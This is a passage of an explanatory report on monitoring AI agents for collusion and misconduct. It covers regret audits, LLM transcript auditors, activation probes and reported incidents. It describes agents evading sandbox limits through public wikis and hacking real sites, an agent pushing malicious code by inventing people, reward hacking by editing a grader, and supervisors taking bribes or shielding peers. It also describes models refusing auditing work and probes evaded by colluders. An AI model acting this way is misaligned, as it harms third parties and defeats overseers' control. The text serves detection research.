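This version of regret can miss collusion by a seller that knows something about its customers. Suppose that every second round brings 300 bargain hunters, who will pay at most \$5, instead of the usual 100 buyers. The rival always charges \$8. The seller charges the usual buyers \$8 and earns \$200, then charges the bargain hunters \$5 and earns \$300. The best single price, \$5, would have earned \$400 over the two rounds, so the formula shows no regret. Yet the seller could have earned another \$100 by charging the usual buyers \$7 instead of \$8.

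Hartline and colleagues use a similar example to argue for calibrated regret, which lets the auditor replace each price with a different one:

$$R_{\text{cal}}=\max_\sigma\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u_t(\sigma(p_t))-u_t(p_t)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is any rule that assigns a replacement to each price. In the example, the best rule replaces \$8 with \$7 and keeps \$5, which gives a calibrated regret of \$50 a round. If every seller's calibrated regret shrinks towards zero over time, prices approach a competitive equilibrium.

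### What the auditor needs

The auditor doesn't need the agent's source code or the rivals' records. The audit requires:

- the price the seller charged in each round
- the quantity it sold at that price
- the probability with which its algorithm would have chosen each price in that round
- the possible prices and a plausible range for the seller's cost

The probabilities help the auditor estimate what the seller would have sold at other prices. If an agent charges \$7 in one round out of 20 and sells 100 units, the auditor counts those sales as 2,000 and enters zero for the other 19 rounds. The average is 100 units a round, which is the right answer if the agent chose those rounds at random. In general, with $\pi_t(p)$ as the probability of charging $p$, the estimate is

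$$\hat x_t(p)=\begin{cases}x_t(p)/\pi_t(p)&\text{if } p=p_t\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The original audit works only if the agent gives every possible price some chance in every round. Few sellers would want to do that, so Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, dropped the requirement. Their version has four steps:

1. Estimate sales at the prices the agent sometimes charges. For any other price, assume that the seller would have sold as much as at the nearest lower price it does charge. If there is no lower one, assume that every buyer would have bought from it.
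2. For each price the seller charged, find the replacement that would have added the most profit, and add up these gains.
3. Do this for every plausible cost, and keep the lowest total.
4. Add a margin for sampling error. The seller passes if the result is no more than twice the target regret.

The assumption in step 1 puts the burden of proof on the seller. A seller that only ever charged the competitive price of \$6 could fail the audit, because the auditor would have to assume it could have sold just as many units at \$8. This could be a problem for language models, which may settle on a price and stop experimenting. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Claude sellers changed their prices in only 3% of rounds after the first 30, and about two fifths never changed their prices again.

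A language model that sets a price doesn't normally report how likely it was to choose each of the other prices. An auditor might estimate these probabilities by running the same prompt many times. Hartline and colleagues show that an auditor can also estimate them from how often the algorithm chose each price in the past, if its behaviour changes slowly.

### Private costs and long records

A colluding seller can pass the audit if the auditor doesn't know its costs. In the example, suppose the auditor can't rule out a unit cost of \$6. At that cost, the seller would earn \$100 whether it charged \$8 or undercut to \$7, so it would have no regret.

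Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in 100 simulations of two Q-learning sellers, each lasting a million rounds. The sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, although the highest competitive prices were 0.50 and 0.55. The estimated regret of the seller with a true cost of 0.10 was about 0.012, but it fell to about 0.003 if the auditor thought the cost could be 0.30. With a pass mark of 0.006, the seller would fail if the auditor knew its true cost but pass if the auditor thought it could be 0.30.

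One suggestion is that a regulator should investigate the market to narrow the range of reasonable costs. The original proposal accepts some risk that sellers will use algorithms to collude by acting as if their costs were higher, because human sellers can already do this.

The audit may also need a very long record. For the refined version, the number of rounds that guarantees a reliable result is

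$$T\ge 2\ln\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{k\bar p}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi}+1\right)^2$$

where $k$ is the number of possible prices, $\bar p$ the highest price, $r$ the target regret per potential buyer, $\alpha$ the accepted risk of error and $\pi$ the lowest probability of any price the agent uses. Suppose there are ten possible prices up to \$10, the agent charges each at least 5% of the time, and the auditor accepts a 5% risk of error. A target of \$0.50 per buyer would be strict enough to fail the sellers charging \$8. The formula then requires about 290 million rounds. An agent that set a new price every minute would need more than 550 years.

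This is a worst-case guarantee, so a useful audit might need far less data. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is large and suggest using the method in online markets with very frequent transactions. The method would be a poor fit for twenty suppliers that each change their server prices once a day.

### High prices without threats

Even with perfect data, auditors would still have to decide what counts as collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies a market with two sellers. One uses a low-regret learning algorithm, and the other draws its prices at random from a fixed distribution that favours very high prices but includes a range of lower ones. Because the random seller usually charges a lot, the learner does best by charging a lot too, and the random seller profits by occasionally undercutting it.

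The numerical results suggest that prices reach at least 74% of the monopoly level. Both sellers benefit, and with the right odds neither can gain by switching algorithms. Yet the random seller can't threaten its rival, because it never reacts to what the rival does.

Hartline and colleagues reply that their audit would catch the random seller, whose calibrated regret stays high. Prices can't remain above the competitive level if both sellers have vanishing calibrated regret. This protection depends on using calibrated regret, since in a market constructed in the same paper, both sellers have vanishing ordinary regret but still charge high prices in a substantial share of rounds.

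It is less clear what the random seller has done wrong. "One way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb," Aaron Roth, one of Arunachaleswaran's co-authors, told Quanta Magazine, adding that being dumb has not historically been illegal. Jason Hartline, who co-wrote both audit papers, replied that collusion is "a two-way thing", so a seller must be able to avoid it by its own actions. He would allow only pricing algorithms with low calibrated regret. He and his colleagues argue that this would be a small burden, since sellers use algorithms to make money and good ones are readily available.

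Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, concedes that an auditor can't distinguish a seller that deliberately leads prices upwards from one that charges too much out of ignorance. He classes both as non-competitive. A failed audit is therefore evidence that a seller isn't competing well, which is weaker than evidence of collusion. Many of the GPT sellers that overcharged would presumably fail the audit.

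### Screens and field evidence

Competition authorities usually start with simpler tests, called screens. Idowu and colleagues describe how regulators of wholesale electricity markets look for clustered prices and for companies that withhold capacity at the same time. In public procurement, statistical models trained on past cartel cases screen for collusion based on how bids are spread and whether firms take turns winning. Models trained in one country can work in others, and some screens remain useful when only some of the bidders collude. Researchers have also proposed searching companies' public statements for signals to rivals.

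A screen can work without estimates of costs or of how likely an agent was to choose each price, but it only identifies cases worth investigating. It may also depend on patterns from human cartels that agents do not reproduce. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, the sellers in a settled market typically charged the same price to the cent. Some DeepSeek markets settled near the competitive price, so matching prices alone would not have distinguished collusion from competition. An authority could use a screen to choose suspects and then audit their regret.

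Regret is much easier to measure in auctions, because the rules determine what would have happened with a different bid. Suppose an agent whose costs are \$4 bids \$9 for a contract and loses to a bid of \$8. A bid of \$7 would have won and earned \$3, so its regret is \$3. If two contractors' agents take turns losing like this, both accumulate regret. An auditor who has all the bids can calculate regret for any assumed cost without waiting for the agents to experiment. Hartline describes a related method for finding the combinations of private value and regret that fit a bidder's behaviour in online advertising auctions.

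Most evidence from real markets concerns older software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* reports that in the German petrol-station study, margins rose only after both local competitors had adopted pricing software. We would expect this if the algorithms were responding to each other, and a general rise in costs would not explain it. But the comparison doesn't show how the algorithms kept margins high.

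Brown and MacKay (2023) found that prices also rise for all sellers when some can reprice faster than others. Musolff (2022) documented repricing patterns on Amazon that are consistent with tacit collusion but do not prove it. Fish and colleagues note that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI pricing tools.

### What a marketplace can see

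An outside regulator can collect public prices, but it usually has to ask companies for their sales and costs. A marketplace already has every seller's prices and sales on its site, and it can record which offers each buyer saw. If it runs auctions, it can also recalculate the result for any alternative bid.

The marketplace can run experiments too. Suppose it paid for a discount on one supplier's servers and showed the discount to a random tenth of buyers. It could then estimate how many servers the supplier would have sold at the lower price, even if the supplier's agent had never tried that price. This would avoid one of the main weaknesses of the regret audit.

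Costs would still be a problem, because sellers rarely share them. Hartline and colleagues suggest a partial solution for marketplaces that provide pricing tools. Such a tool could log the cost each seller enters, and the marketplace could check whether the seller's prices were competitive for that cost. A seller could enter a false figure, but its agent would then set prices for the wrong cost. The marketplace also can't see sales on other sites unless companies pool their records.

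A marketplace that takes a share of each sale may have little reason to check whether prices are too high, and it could even be involved in the collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso on "vertical tacit collusion", in which platforms and sellers independently learn complementary ways to exploit the biases of shoppers' AI agents. To detect this, a regulator would probably need the sellers' prices and records of how the marketplace ranked and displayed offers.

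## Reading agents' messages and reasoning at scale

Prices and sales can show that suppliers on the server marketplace charge too much, but they seldom show why. The agents' messages or chains of thought might reveal the reason. A provider that serves many of the suppliers could hold a million transcripts, far more than its staff could read, so it would probably have a language model read them first.

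Suppose the provider suspects that a false rumour of a chip shortage spread among the suppliers' agents and caused the price rises. It could review the transcripts in five steps:

1. Select the transcripts. A search for words such as "shortage" finds leads quickly. A random sample shows how common the rumour is, and may turn up wording that nobody thought to search for.
2. Give a language model a written definition of what to look for. The model labels each transcript and quotes the passage behind each label.
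3. Group the passages, for example by the reason each agent gave for raising its price.
4. Have people check some of the transcripts, including ones the model considered harmless.
5. Follow a theme across agents. If several agents mentioned the same delivery date, search every transcript for that date and put the results in order of time.

The last step can help show whether the rumour spread between agents or came from a news story they all read. The provider may still be unable to trace the rumour to its source, because the agent that started it could run on a competitor's model.

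Checking a sample of a model's labels by hand shows how far to trust them. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) had a language model label which of two options each message in a group discussion argued for. Three people then independently labelled 60 of the messages. Their majority view matched the model's label 97% of the time, and the model agreed with each person about as well as the people agreed with one another. But 60 messages is a small sample, so the true rate of disagreement could be above 10%.

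Missed cases are harder to count. Suppose the model flags 2,000 of 100,000 transcripts, and a reviewer reads 300 of the others without finding the rumour. About 1% of the unflagged transcripts, or 980, could still plausibly contain it. The reviewer could learn more from the same effort by concentrating on transcripts that the model almost flagged, or by mixing in known examples to see whether the model flags them.

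### How much misconduct AI auditors catch

In October 2026, Hall and Thompson tested AI auditors on transcripts from MALT, METR's collection of records of advanced models attempting software and AI research tasks. Human reviewers had already labelled some of the transcripts for misconduct. Hall and Thompson gave METR's original prompt to five auditors: GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

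The strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating to raise a score) and about 80% of the sandbagging (hiding capabilities) while wrongly flagging 5% of harmless transcripts. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a summary of the study, reports 98% for GPT-5 on reward hacking and 71% to 81% for sandbagging.

In one of the easy cases, OpenAI's o3 changed the function that scored its work, then wrote in its chain of thought that the scorer would now accept every submission. All the auditors flagged it, but they missed some subtler cases. The sandbagging result is weaker evidence, because most of those cases came from models told to sabotage a task, with the instruction later edited out of their reasoning. A model that hid its abilities without being told to might write about it differently. Both tests also concern misconduct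 by individual agents, so they don't show how well an auditor would recognise collusion.

Models may also refuse to act as auditors. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 would not label the transcripts, much as commercial models had refused to process Hugging Face's attack data. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept the original so they could compare their results with METR's. When METR used AI analysts to study the Hugging Face attack, one model often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

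Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not good enough where it is important to catch almost every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misconduct is. An estimate can allow for the auditor's errors. If the auditor flags a share $q$ of all transcripts, catches a share $s$ of the bad ones and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones, the share of bad transcripts is

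$$b=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

If an auditor catches 98% of bad transcripts, wrongly flags 5% of good ones, and flags 6.86% of all transcripts, then 2% of the transcripts are bad. This estimate depends on knowing the false-alarm rate accurately. If the true rate were 4.9%, the correct estimate would be about 0.1 percentage points higher. That error hardly matters when 2% of transcripts are bad, but when only one in 1,000 is bad, it is as large as the rate being estimated.

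### One bad transcript in 1,000

OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches in Hall and Thompson's study, a precision of 40%. A 98% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would produce that ratio if about 3% of transcripts were bad. Most deployed agents presumably misbehave much less often, which lowers precision, as it did for the LumiMAS detector:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{sb}{sb+f(1-b)}$$

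A better auditor might catch 98% of bad transcripts and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones. The table shows the results it would get from reading a million transcripts.

| Share of transcripts that are bad | Real cases caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 98,000 | 18,000 | 84% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,800 | 19,800 | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 980 | 19,980 | 4.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98 | 19,998 | 0.5% |

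If one transcript in 1,000 is bad and each alarm takes ten minutes to check, one person would need almost 3,500 hours to check all the alarms. Raising the catch rate to 100% would barely help, because it would add only 20 real cases. To make half the alarms real, the provider would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1%, and such a strict threshold would probably miss many more bad transcripts.

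A second model could check the first one's alarms. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 960 of the real cases and 400 of the false alarms, raising precision to about 71%. But language models tend to make the same mistakes. If the second model repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 10,000 would remain and precision would be about 9%.

Looking at groups can help more. Among 100 harmless agents, this auditor would wrongly flag two on average. If it flagged 30 of the 100 agents that used one server, chance would be a very poor explanation, even though any one of those flags might be false. The provider would still have to rule out a harmless common cause, such as a hacking test that makes every agent look like an attacker. A single flag wouldn't be enough to treat a whole group as suspicious, since about 87% of harmless groups of 100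 would contain at least one.

### Pooling activations across a group

Monitors that judge agents one at a time do worse when the agents divide the work among themselves. Messages can also carry hidden content. Some researchers therefore look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise a pattern in them.

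Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, combine probe results from a whole group. Their benchmark, NARCBench, includes 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents discusses a decision and votes. In the collusion runs, two of the agents first make a secret plan to push through a particular option. Rose and colleagues compare the activations of colluding and honest agents to find a direction $d$ that separates them. An agent with activations $z_j$ gets the score

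$$s_j=z_j\cdot d$$

and a higher score means that the agent looks more like a colluder. One way to judge the group is to take its highest score. Another is to compare the two highest scores with the two lowest:

$$S=\frac{s_{[1]}+s_{[2]}}{2}-\frac{s_{[3]}+s_{[4]}}{2}$$

where $s_{[1]}$ is the highest. Suppose one committee scores 3.0, 2.8, 0.2 and 0.0, and another scores 3.0, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. Their highest scores are the same, but the second measure gives 2.8 for the first committee and 1.6 for the second, where only one agent stands out. A third method measures how similar the activations of each pair of agents are, which might reveal collusion even if no agent has an unusual score. Rose and colleagues know of no method that is best in every case, because the answer depends on how many agents collude and how clearly it shows in their activations.

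In a card game where two of four agents secretly signalled to each other, the best method using probes trained on the committees reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on each of four open-weight models. AUROC is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen colluding group a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Claude Sonnet, which read only the text and had some examples from the probes' training data, detected 11 of the 20 colluding runs. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the best method varied by task and an operator would have to choose one in advance.

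A monitor that checks a conversation after every round also has more chances to raise a false alarm. Rose and colleagues suggest treating the evidence like a series of bets. The monitor starts with a stake of 1. After each round it calculates a p-value $p$ for the group's score and multiplies its stake by

$$F(p)=\frac{1-p+p\ln p}{p(\ln p)^2}$$

A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by about 4.5, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.64. If the p-values are valid and the monitor raises an alarm only when the stake reaches 100, at most 1% of honest conversations will trigger an alarm, however long they last. Four rounds in a row with a p-value of 0.01 would be enough to trigger it, but three would fall just short.

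### Probes that detect an instruction

In the committee runs, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. Mohsin and Rahman suspected that probes were detecting the instruction rather than collusion. They built a larger set of 2,500 discussions among three to eight agents, including some agents that received the same instruction but refused it. A probe trained using Rose and colleagues' method could not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46).

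They also found that scoring a discussion after the vote makes detection look easier than it is. A rule that only checked whether anyone had voted for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.99, though it could detect nothing before the vote. The table shows how many of 1,000 collusion attempts other monitors caught before the vote, with thresholds set to allow false alarms in 1% of the comparison discussions.

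| Monitor | What it reads | Attempts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B as a judge | Public messages | 10% |
| Mistral-Small-24B as a judge | Public messages | 25% |
| Probe trained on colluders and honest agents | Activations | 6% |
| Probe also trained on refusers and other lookalikes | Activations | 86% |
| Probe trained on agents that chose whether to collude | Activations | 45% |

The probe behind the 86% result also relies heavily on the instruction. Its AUROC for distinguishing colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61 when the instruction and private messages were removed from what the model had read. The probe also flagged 59% of the attempts in which the colluders never acted on their instruction.

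Mohsin and Rahman looked for a signal of the decision itself by giving agents the same instruction and letting each choose whether to follow it. A probe trained on those choices still had an AUROC of 0.73 without the instruction. However, when used as an alarm, the probe missed more than half of the attempts, and training it on more examples did not improve it.

The text judges may have done badly partly because there was little evidence to find. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the target option before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman built a classifier that used a complete record of which option every agent supported in every round, and it caught only 5% of attempts. They treat this as a ceiling for monitors that read public messages, but it can't be a strict one, because the Mistral judge, which could also use cues such as tone, caught 25%.

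A probe that detects instructions can still be useful when someone slips an instruction into an agent's input, or when a model acquires a harmful goal in training that appears in no prompt. Mohsin and Rahman tested the second case by training some agents to tend to collude. At the threshold set in the earlier tests, the instruction-reading probe flagged every group that contained these agents, but it also flagged 21% to 28% of groups without them. The choice-based probe raised no false alarms but caught 14% of the colluding groups.

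Evidence on how well probes detect unprompted collusion is mixed. Rose and colleagues report an outside test in which the coordination was mentioned in the transcripts of only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, and say their probes partly worked on tests of this kind. Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than chance on a different set, where agents discussed their collusion openly, while a simple classifier that counted words reached an AUROC of 0.89. A monitor that used probes instead of text review would have missed these easier cases.

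Probes, too, would raise mostly false alarms if collusion were rare. If one group in 1,000 colluded, and a probe caught 86% of attempts with a 1% false-alarm rate, only about one in 13 of its alarms would be correct. When Mohsin and Rahman moved their probe to a new task without adjusting its threshold, the false-alarm rate rose to between 2.5% and 4%. When they told agents about the monitor and told the colluders to evade it, the share of attempts caught fell from 87% to 55%, although resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss.

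All these probes need access to the internals of every agent's model. Neither a marketplace nor a deployer that rents a closed model has this access. A provider could run a probe on its own models, but on the server marketplace it would see only some of the agents. To cover them all, rival providers would each have to score their own agents and share the results. Mohsin and Rahman ran every agent in a group on the same model, so their results don't show whether scores from different models would be comparable.

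### Agents that police one another

Another option is to let agents report misconduct by their peers. In the newsletter *Import AI 472*, Clark describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems. Their instructions prohibited cheating. They could post on a public board, message one another and read every accepted solution in a shared library.

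After 57 minutes, when the group had solved 37 problems, one agent found a flaw in the automated grader. The exploit spread through the library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get credit for the other 34. Nine agents cheated readily and five joined in after hesitating. Another 24 refused and objected, some by warning others or reporting the flaw. The remaining 62 never knew what was happening.

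The objectors outnumbered the cheats but could not stop them. They had no way to dispute a false proof, remove it from the library or penalise the agent behind it. They could report problems to the organisers, but nobody was monitoring that channel in real time. Each false solution also removed a problem from the pool, so honest agents could no longer solve it. Some converts saw the grader accept false proofs and decided that the warning about cheating was a bluff.

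Even so, the reports could have been a useful warning. Several agents described the flaw in technical detail, including some that had exploited it, and a person who read two or three of those reports could have paused the experiment. The researchers recommend giving agents visible communication channels, along with ways to resolve disputes and apply gradually stronger penalties. However, this was a single experiment, and its agents were competing for problems, so cheating by one harmed the others. The agents on OpenAI's message board gained from one another's help, and agents in that position may have less reason to report anything.

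A deployer could instead appoint one agent to supervise the rest, but the supervisor may be biased. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) covers a study of seven models by researchers in Berkeley and Santa Cruz. The study suggests that an agent may inflate its review of another agent's work if a bad review could get the other agent shut down. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether models are also too lenient towards models from the same company.

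A supervisor can also be bribed. In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) ran 4,320 games in which five agents could contribute points to a shared fund. One agent led the group and could fine the others. In one version, each contributed point paid half a point to every player, so an agent that contributed 10 points got 5 back, while the group as a whole received 25. Contributing nothing therefore left an agent 5 points better off, unless the leader fined it. In some games, agents could also offer the leader private payments.

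When GPT-5.6 Luna played all the roles, leaders fined non-contributors that offered no payment an average of 7.7 points, and those that offered a payment an average of 1.8. In the version above, an agent that offered a one-point bribe and received the average 1.8-point fine would lose 2.8 points and still come out ahead. Leaders told to put the group's earnings first imposed smaller fines overall, but their fines were still about 70% lower for agents that offered payments. The leaders could see every contribution, so the lower fines were not caused by a failure to detect free riding.

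Publishing each player's contributions, offers to the leader and fines did not solve the problem. In the GPT groups, offers to the leader rose three- to fourfold. Baltaji and Varshney also added an agent that never contributed and always offered the leader one point. In those games, publishing this information reduced the group's earnings by 12% to 15%, except under leaders told to put the group first, where the change was not significant. One likely reason is that the other agents could see that paying the leader worked.

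Groups of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents rarely offered bribes, but their leaders often punished too heavily. When the agent that never contributed joined these groups, some leaders raised fines so much that the penalties added to the group's losses.

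## Watching agents from outside the companies

People without access to a company's transcripts can still read what its agents leave in public. After the attack on Hugging Face, four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, searched for such traces. On 4 September 2026 they used collusion.wiki to publish about 18,000 posts by AI agents. Most came from DSE wiki, a 25-year-old German site about programming that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade.

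### How the researchers chose where to look

An AI company may let its agents read the internet but not post on it. The researchers looked for kinds of website where that restriction might fail, and Willison (2026) quotes their account in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, which kinds of software had this weakness, and its answers included forums, bulletin boards and early wikis. They then asked it for well-known examples of each kind. The second wiki program it listed appears to be the one behind DSE wiki, or a closely related one.

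This was one of several methods they tried. It can find a group of agents that nobody has seen before, because the searcher doesn't need to know what the agents call themselves or write about. But it works only if the searcher correctly guesses how the agents might be able to post.

It also helped that the wiki was almost inactive, because the agents' nearly 17,000 edits would have been much harder to notice on a busy site. Stan (2026) writes in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that no monitoring system caught the agents. But a human moderator noticed the edits and began cleaning them up as spam on 2 June, three months before the researchers published. The moderator had little reason to suspect that the spam came from an AI company's experiments.

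### What the edit history showed

DSE wiki keeps a copy of every edit longer than 64 characters, even if someone later deletes the page. The researchers used these copies to rebuild most of the deleted pages, but some short messages are permanently lost. A related wiki kept only edits longer than 100 characters.

The history shows that the agents first tried to edit a public wiki on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May, when they posted lists of links useful for their tasks on DSE wiki. On 16 June they began to address one another directly, and over the following week they made about 13,000 edits. Their tasks usually consisted of five timed questions with long waits between them. In one case, the agents believed they had almost 16 minutes for the first question and then more than 43 minutes before the second. They could use the wait to search the web, run experiments and read what others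 had posted.

Some exchanges are good evidence that one agent influenced another. On 20 June an agent described a way around a restriction on its network access, and 14 minutes later another agent referred to those instructions and reported that the method had worked. A shared model might lead two agents to the same idea, but it wouldn't explain that reference. The second agent's report is the only evidence in the history that the method worked. The names in the history are also unreliable, since some agents impersonated the site's moderators.

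### Whose agents they were

The agents gave themselves about 3,700 different names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* adds that about 98.5% of the agents' edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI often uses.

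Neither hosting on Azure nor an agent's claim about who made it would be enough evidence alone, because Azure has many customers and an agent can be wrong about its maker. For example, *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) describes agents running on Tencent's cloud that sometimes identified themselves as Anthropic's Claude, probably mistakenly.

The best evidence that the agents were OpenAI's is the timing of visits from OpenAI's addresses, recorded in the wiki's public visitor log. The agents almost stopped editing on 22 June, a day after the first visit, and 33 OpenAI addresses visited on 26 June. Another company's agents would have had no obvious reason to stop just after OpenAI's staff arrived. The researchers still described the attribution as partly an educated guess, but OpenAI later confirmed it.

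Without the agents' chains of thought, the researchers couldn't establish what the agents understood about their restrictions or why they broke them. The setting of the task is also uncertain. Ars Technica describes it as probably a test of hacking ability, but the posts are mostly about web searches.

The posts also don't explain how so many agents came to use the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that training may have rewarded earlier agents for using it, so later ones already knew where to go. OpenAI could check this by reading the reasoning each agent wrote before its first visit, which would show whether the agent found the wiki through a search or went straight there.

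### When OpenAI knew

OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it. In its statement, as Nolan describes it, the company did not say when it had learned of the wiki. OpenAI called the episode misalignment, where an AI system fails to follow human intentions, and said it was similar to cases the company had already disclosed. It also argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents, and promised to publish a framework for doing so.

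Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet. The visitor records suggest an earlier date, almost eleven weeks before publication. Both could be right if the employees who visited in June didn't tell the officials who later decided what to disclose. Something similar had happened with the message board on OpenAI's own server.

The visits are better evidence that OpenAI knew what was on the site than that it intervened. Visits from 33 addresses in one day would be hard to explain if nobody at the company had recognised the content. The agents might have stopped on 22 June because their run had ended, and a few more edits followed on 1 and 2 July.

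Four people also told Reuters that attempts to widen OpenAI's internal investigation met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. Willison points out that this denial doesn't address whether executives kept the incident quiet. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki from OpenAI but would not give the date, which might have settled part of the dispute.

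### Volunteers find more sites

Within hours of the report, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave its data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the same fingerprints elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes these as the agents' odd names and repeated phrases. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that soon traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most had only a few posts, and the group could not link most of the sites to any company.

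Reuters' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026) draws on six sets of independent investigators and supports the general finding. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, gives examples. Agents made almost 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki and exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. Researcher Kenneth DeGraff found that agents had also picked up access keys that people had left exposed online and used them to query a public database of FBI crime statistics. These site counts overlap, so adding them together would count some sites twice.

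A search for known names and phrases will mostly find more of the same group. It also becomes less reliable once those names and phrases are public, because a prankster can copy them. Activity that the site logged before 4 September is therefore stronger evidence than later activity.

In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) looked instead for shared behaviour, using a public service that scans web addresses for security threats and publishes many of the results. They found about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents using the service to get around limits on their internet access. The earliest case they consider well supported dates from 6 March 2026, when an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics tried increasingly elaborate ways to get them. They also found weaker evidence from November 2025.

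The scans included attempts to hack three public data providers, although the agents were only trying to look things up. Cable and colleagues linked two of the attempts to the agents on the wiki because the targets, tactics and timing matched. Scanning and wiki activity also collapsed on the same day. One of the two targets was an Australian government health site. On the day the research appeared, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. The announcement probably covers the same incident, and if so, it supports the method. Cable and colleagues could not link the third attempt, on a university library in New Mexico, to the known group in the same way.

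### What public logs leave out

All these discoveries depended on sites that keep public records for a long time. If the agents had used a private chat service, or a forum that permanently erased deleted posts, the researchers would probably have found nothing. Even urlquery.net lets users keep scans private, so Cable and colleagues can't rule out successful attacks that they couldn't see. Agents may have been found on old wikis only because they are easy to find there, so the discoveries don't show that agents prefer those sites.

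There is a rough way to estimate how much a search has missed. Suppose one group of volunteers finds 10 sites and another, working separately, finds 12, with 6 sites on both lists. The second group has found 60% of the first group's sites. If it found 60% of all sites, the total would be about

$$\frac{10\times 12}{6}=20$$

and the two groups together would have missed four. But the real groups started from the same fingerprints, so they would tend to find the same sites, which makes the estimate too low. And a site without public logs has no chance of appearing on either list, however many volunteers search.

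A company that deletes stolen credentials or malicious code after an attack protects people, but may also destroy the only record an outsider could have used. The company may also miss some of the material. *Public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace AI attack* describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex found a copy of code from the attack that was still public after the two companies had tried to remove such material.

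Platforms can also detect an attack without recognising that agents are behind it. In May 2026 RubyGems, which distributes software packages, stopped accepting new users after hundreds of bot accounts uploaded more than 500 malicious packages. OffSeq's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* describes this as a spam attack and doesn't mention AI. Cable and colleagues list a RubyGems hack that began on 5 May among the known agent incidents. The dates suggest that these are the same event. If so, RubyGems stopped the agents' uploads before outsiders knew that agents were responsible.

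### The outside tester

An organisation that tests other companies' models has much better records than someone reading a wiki. It launches the agents itself, so it knows which model each one uses and can read its transcript. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had this information when it gave agents a hacking challenge on simulated networks in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the agents could reach real websites without escaping from anything.

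In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but says several attempts came close to succeeding.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
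|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The comparison is less informative than it looks, partly because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, and some later agents built on what it had left behind. The other five models averaged about nine runs each, and a model with a 25% chance of misbehaving in each run would still have about a 7.5% chance of completing nine without an incident. Some task instructions were also faulty and led agents to believe that they could not solve the challenge within the rules, although agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too.

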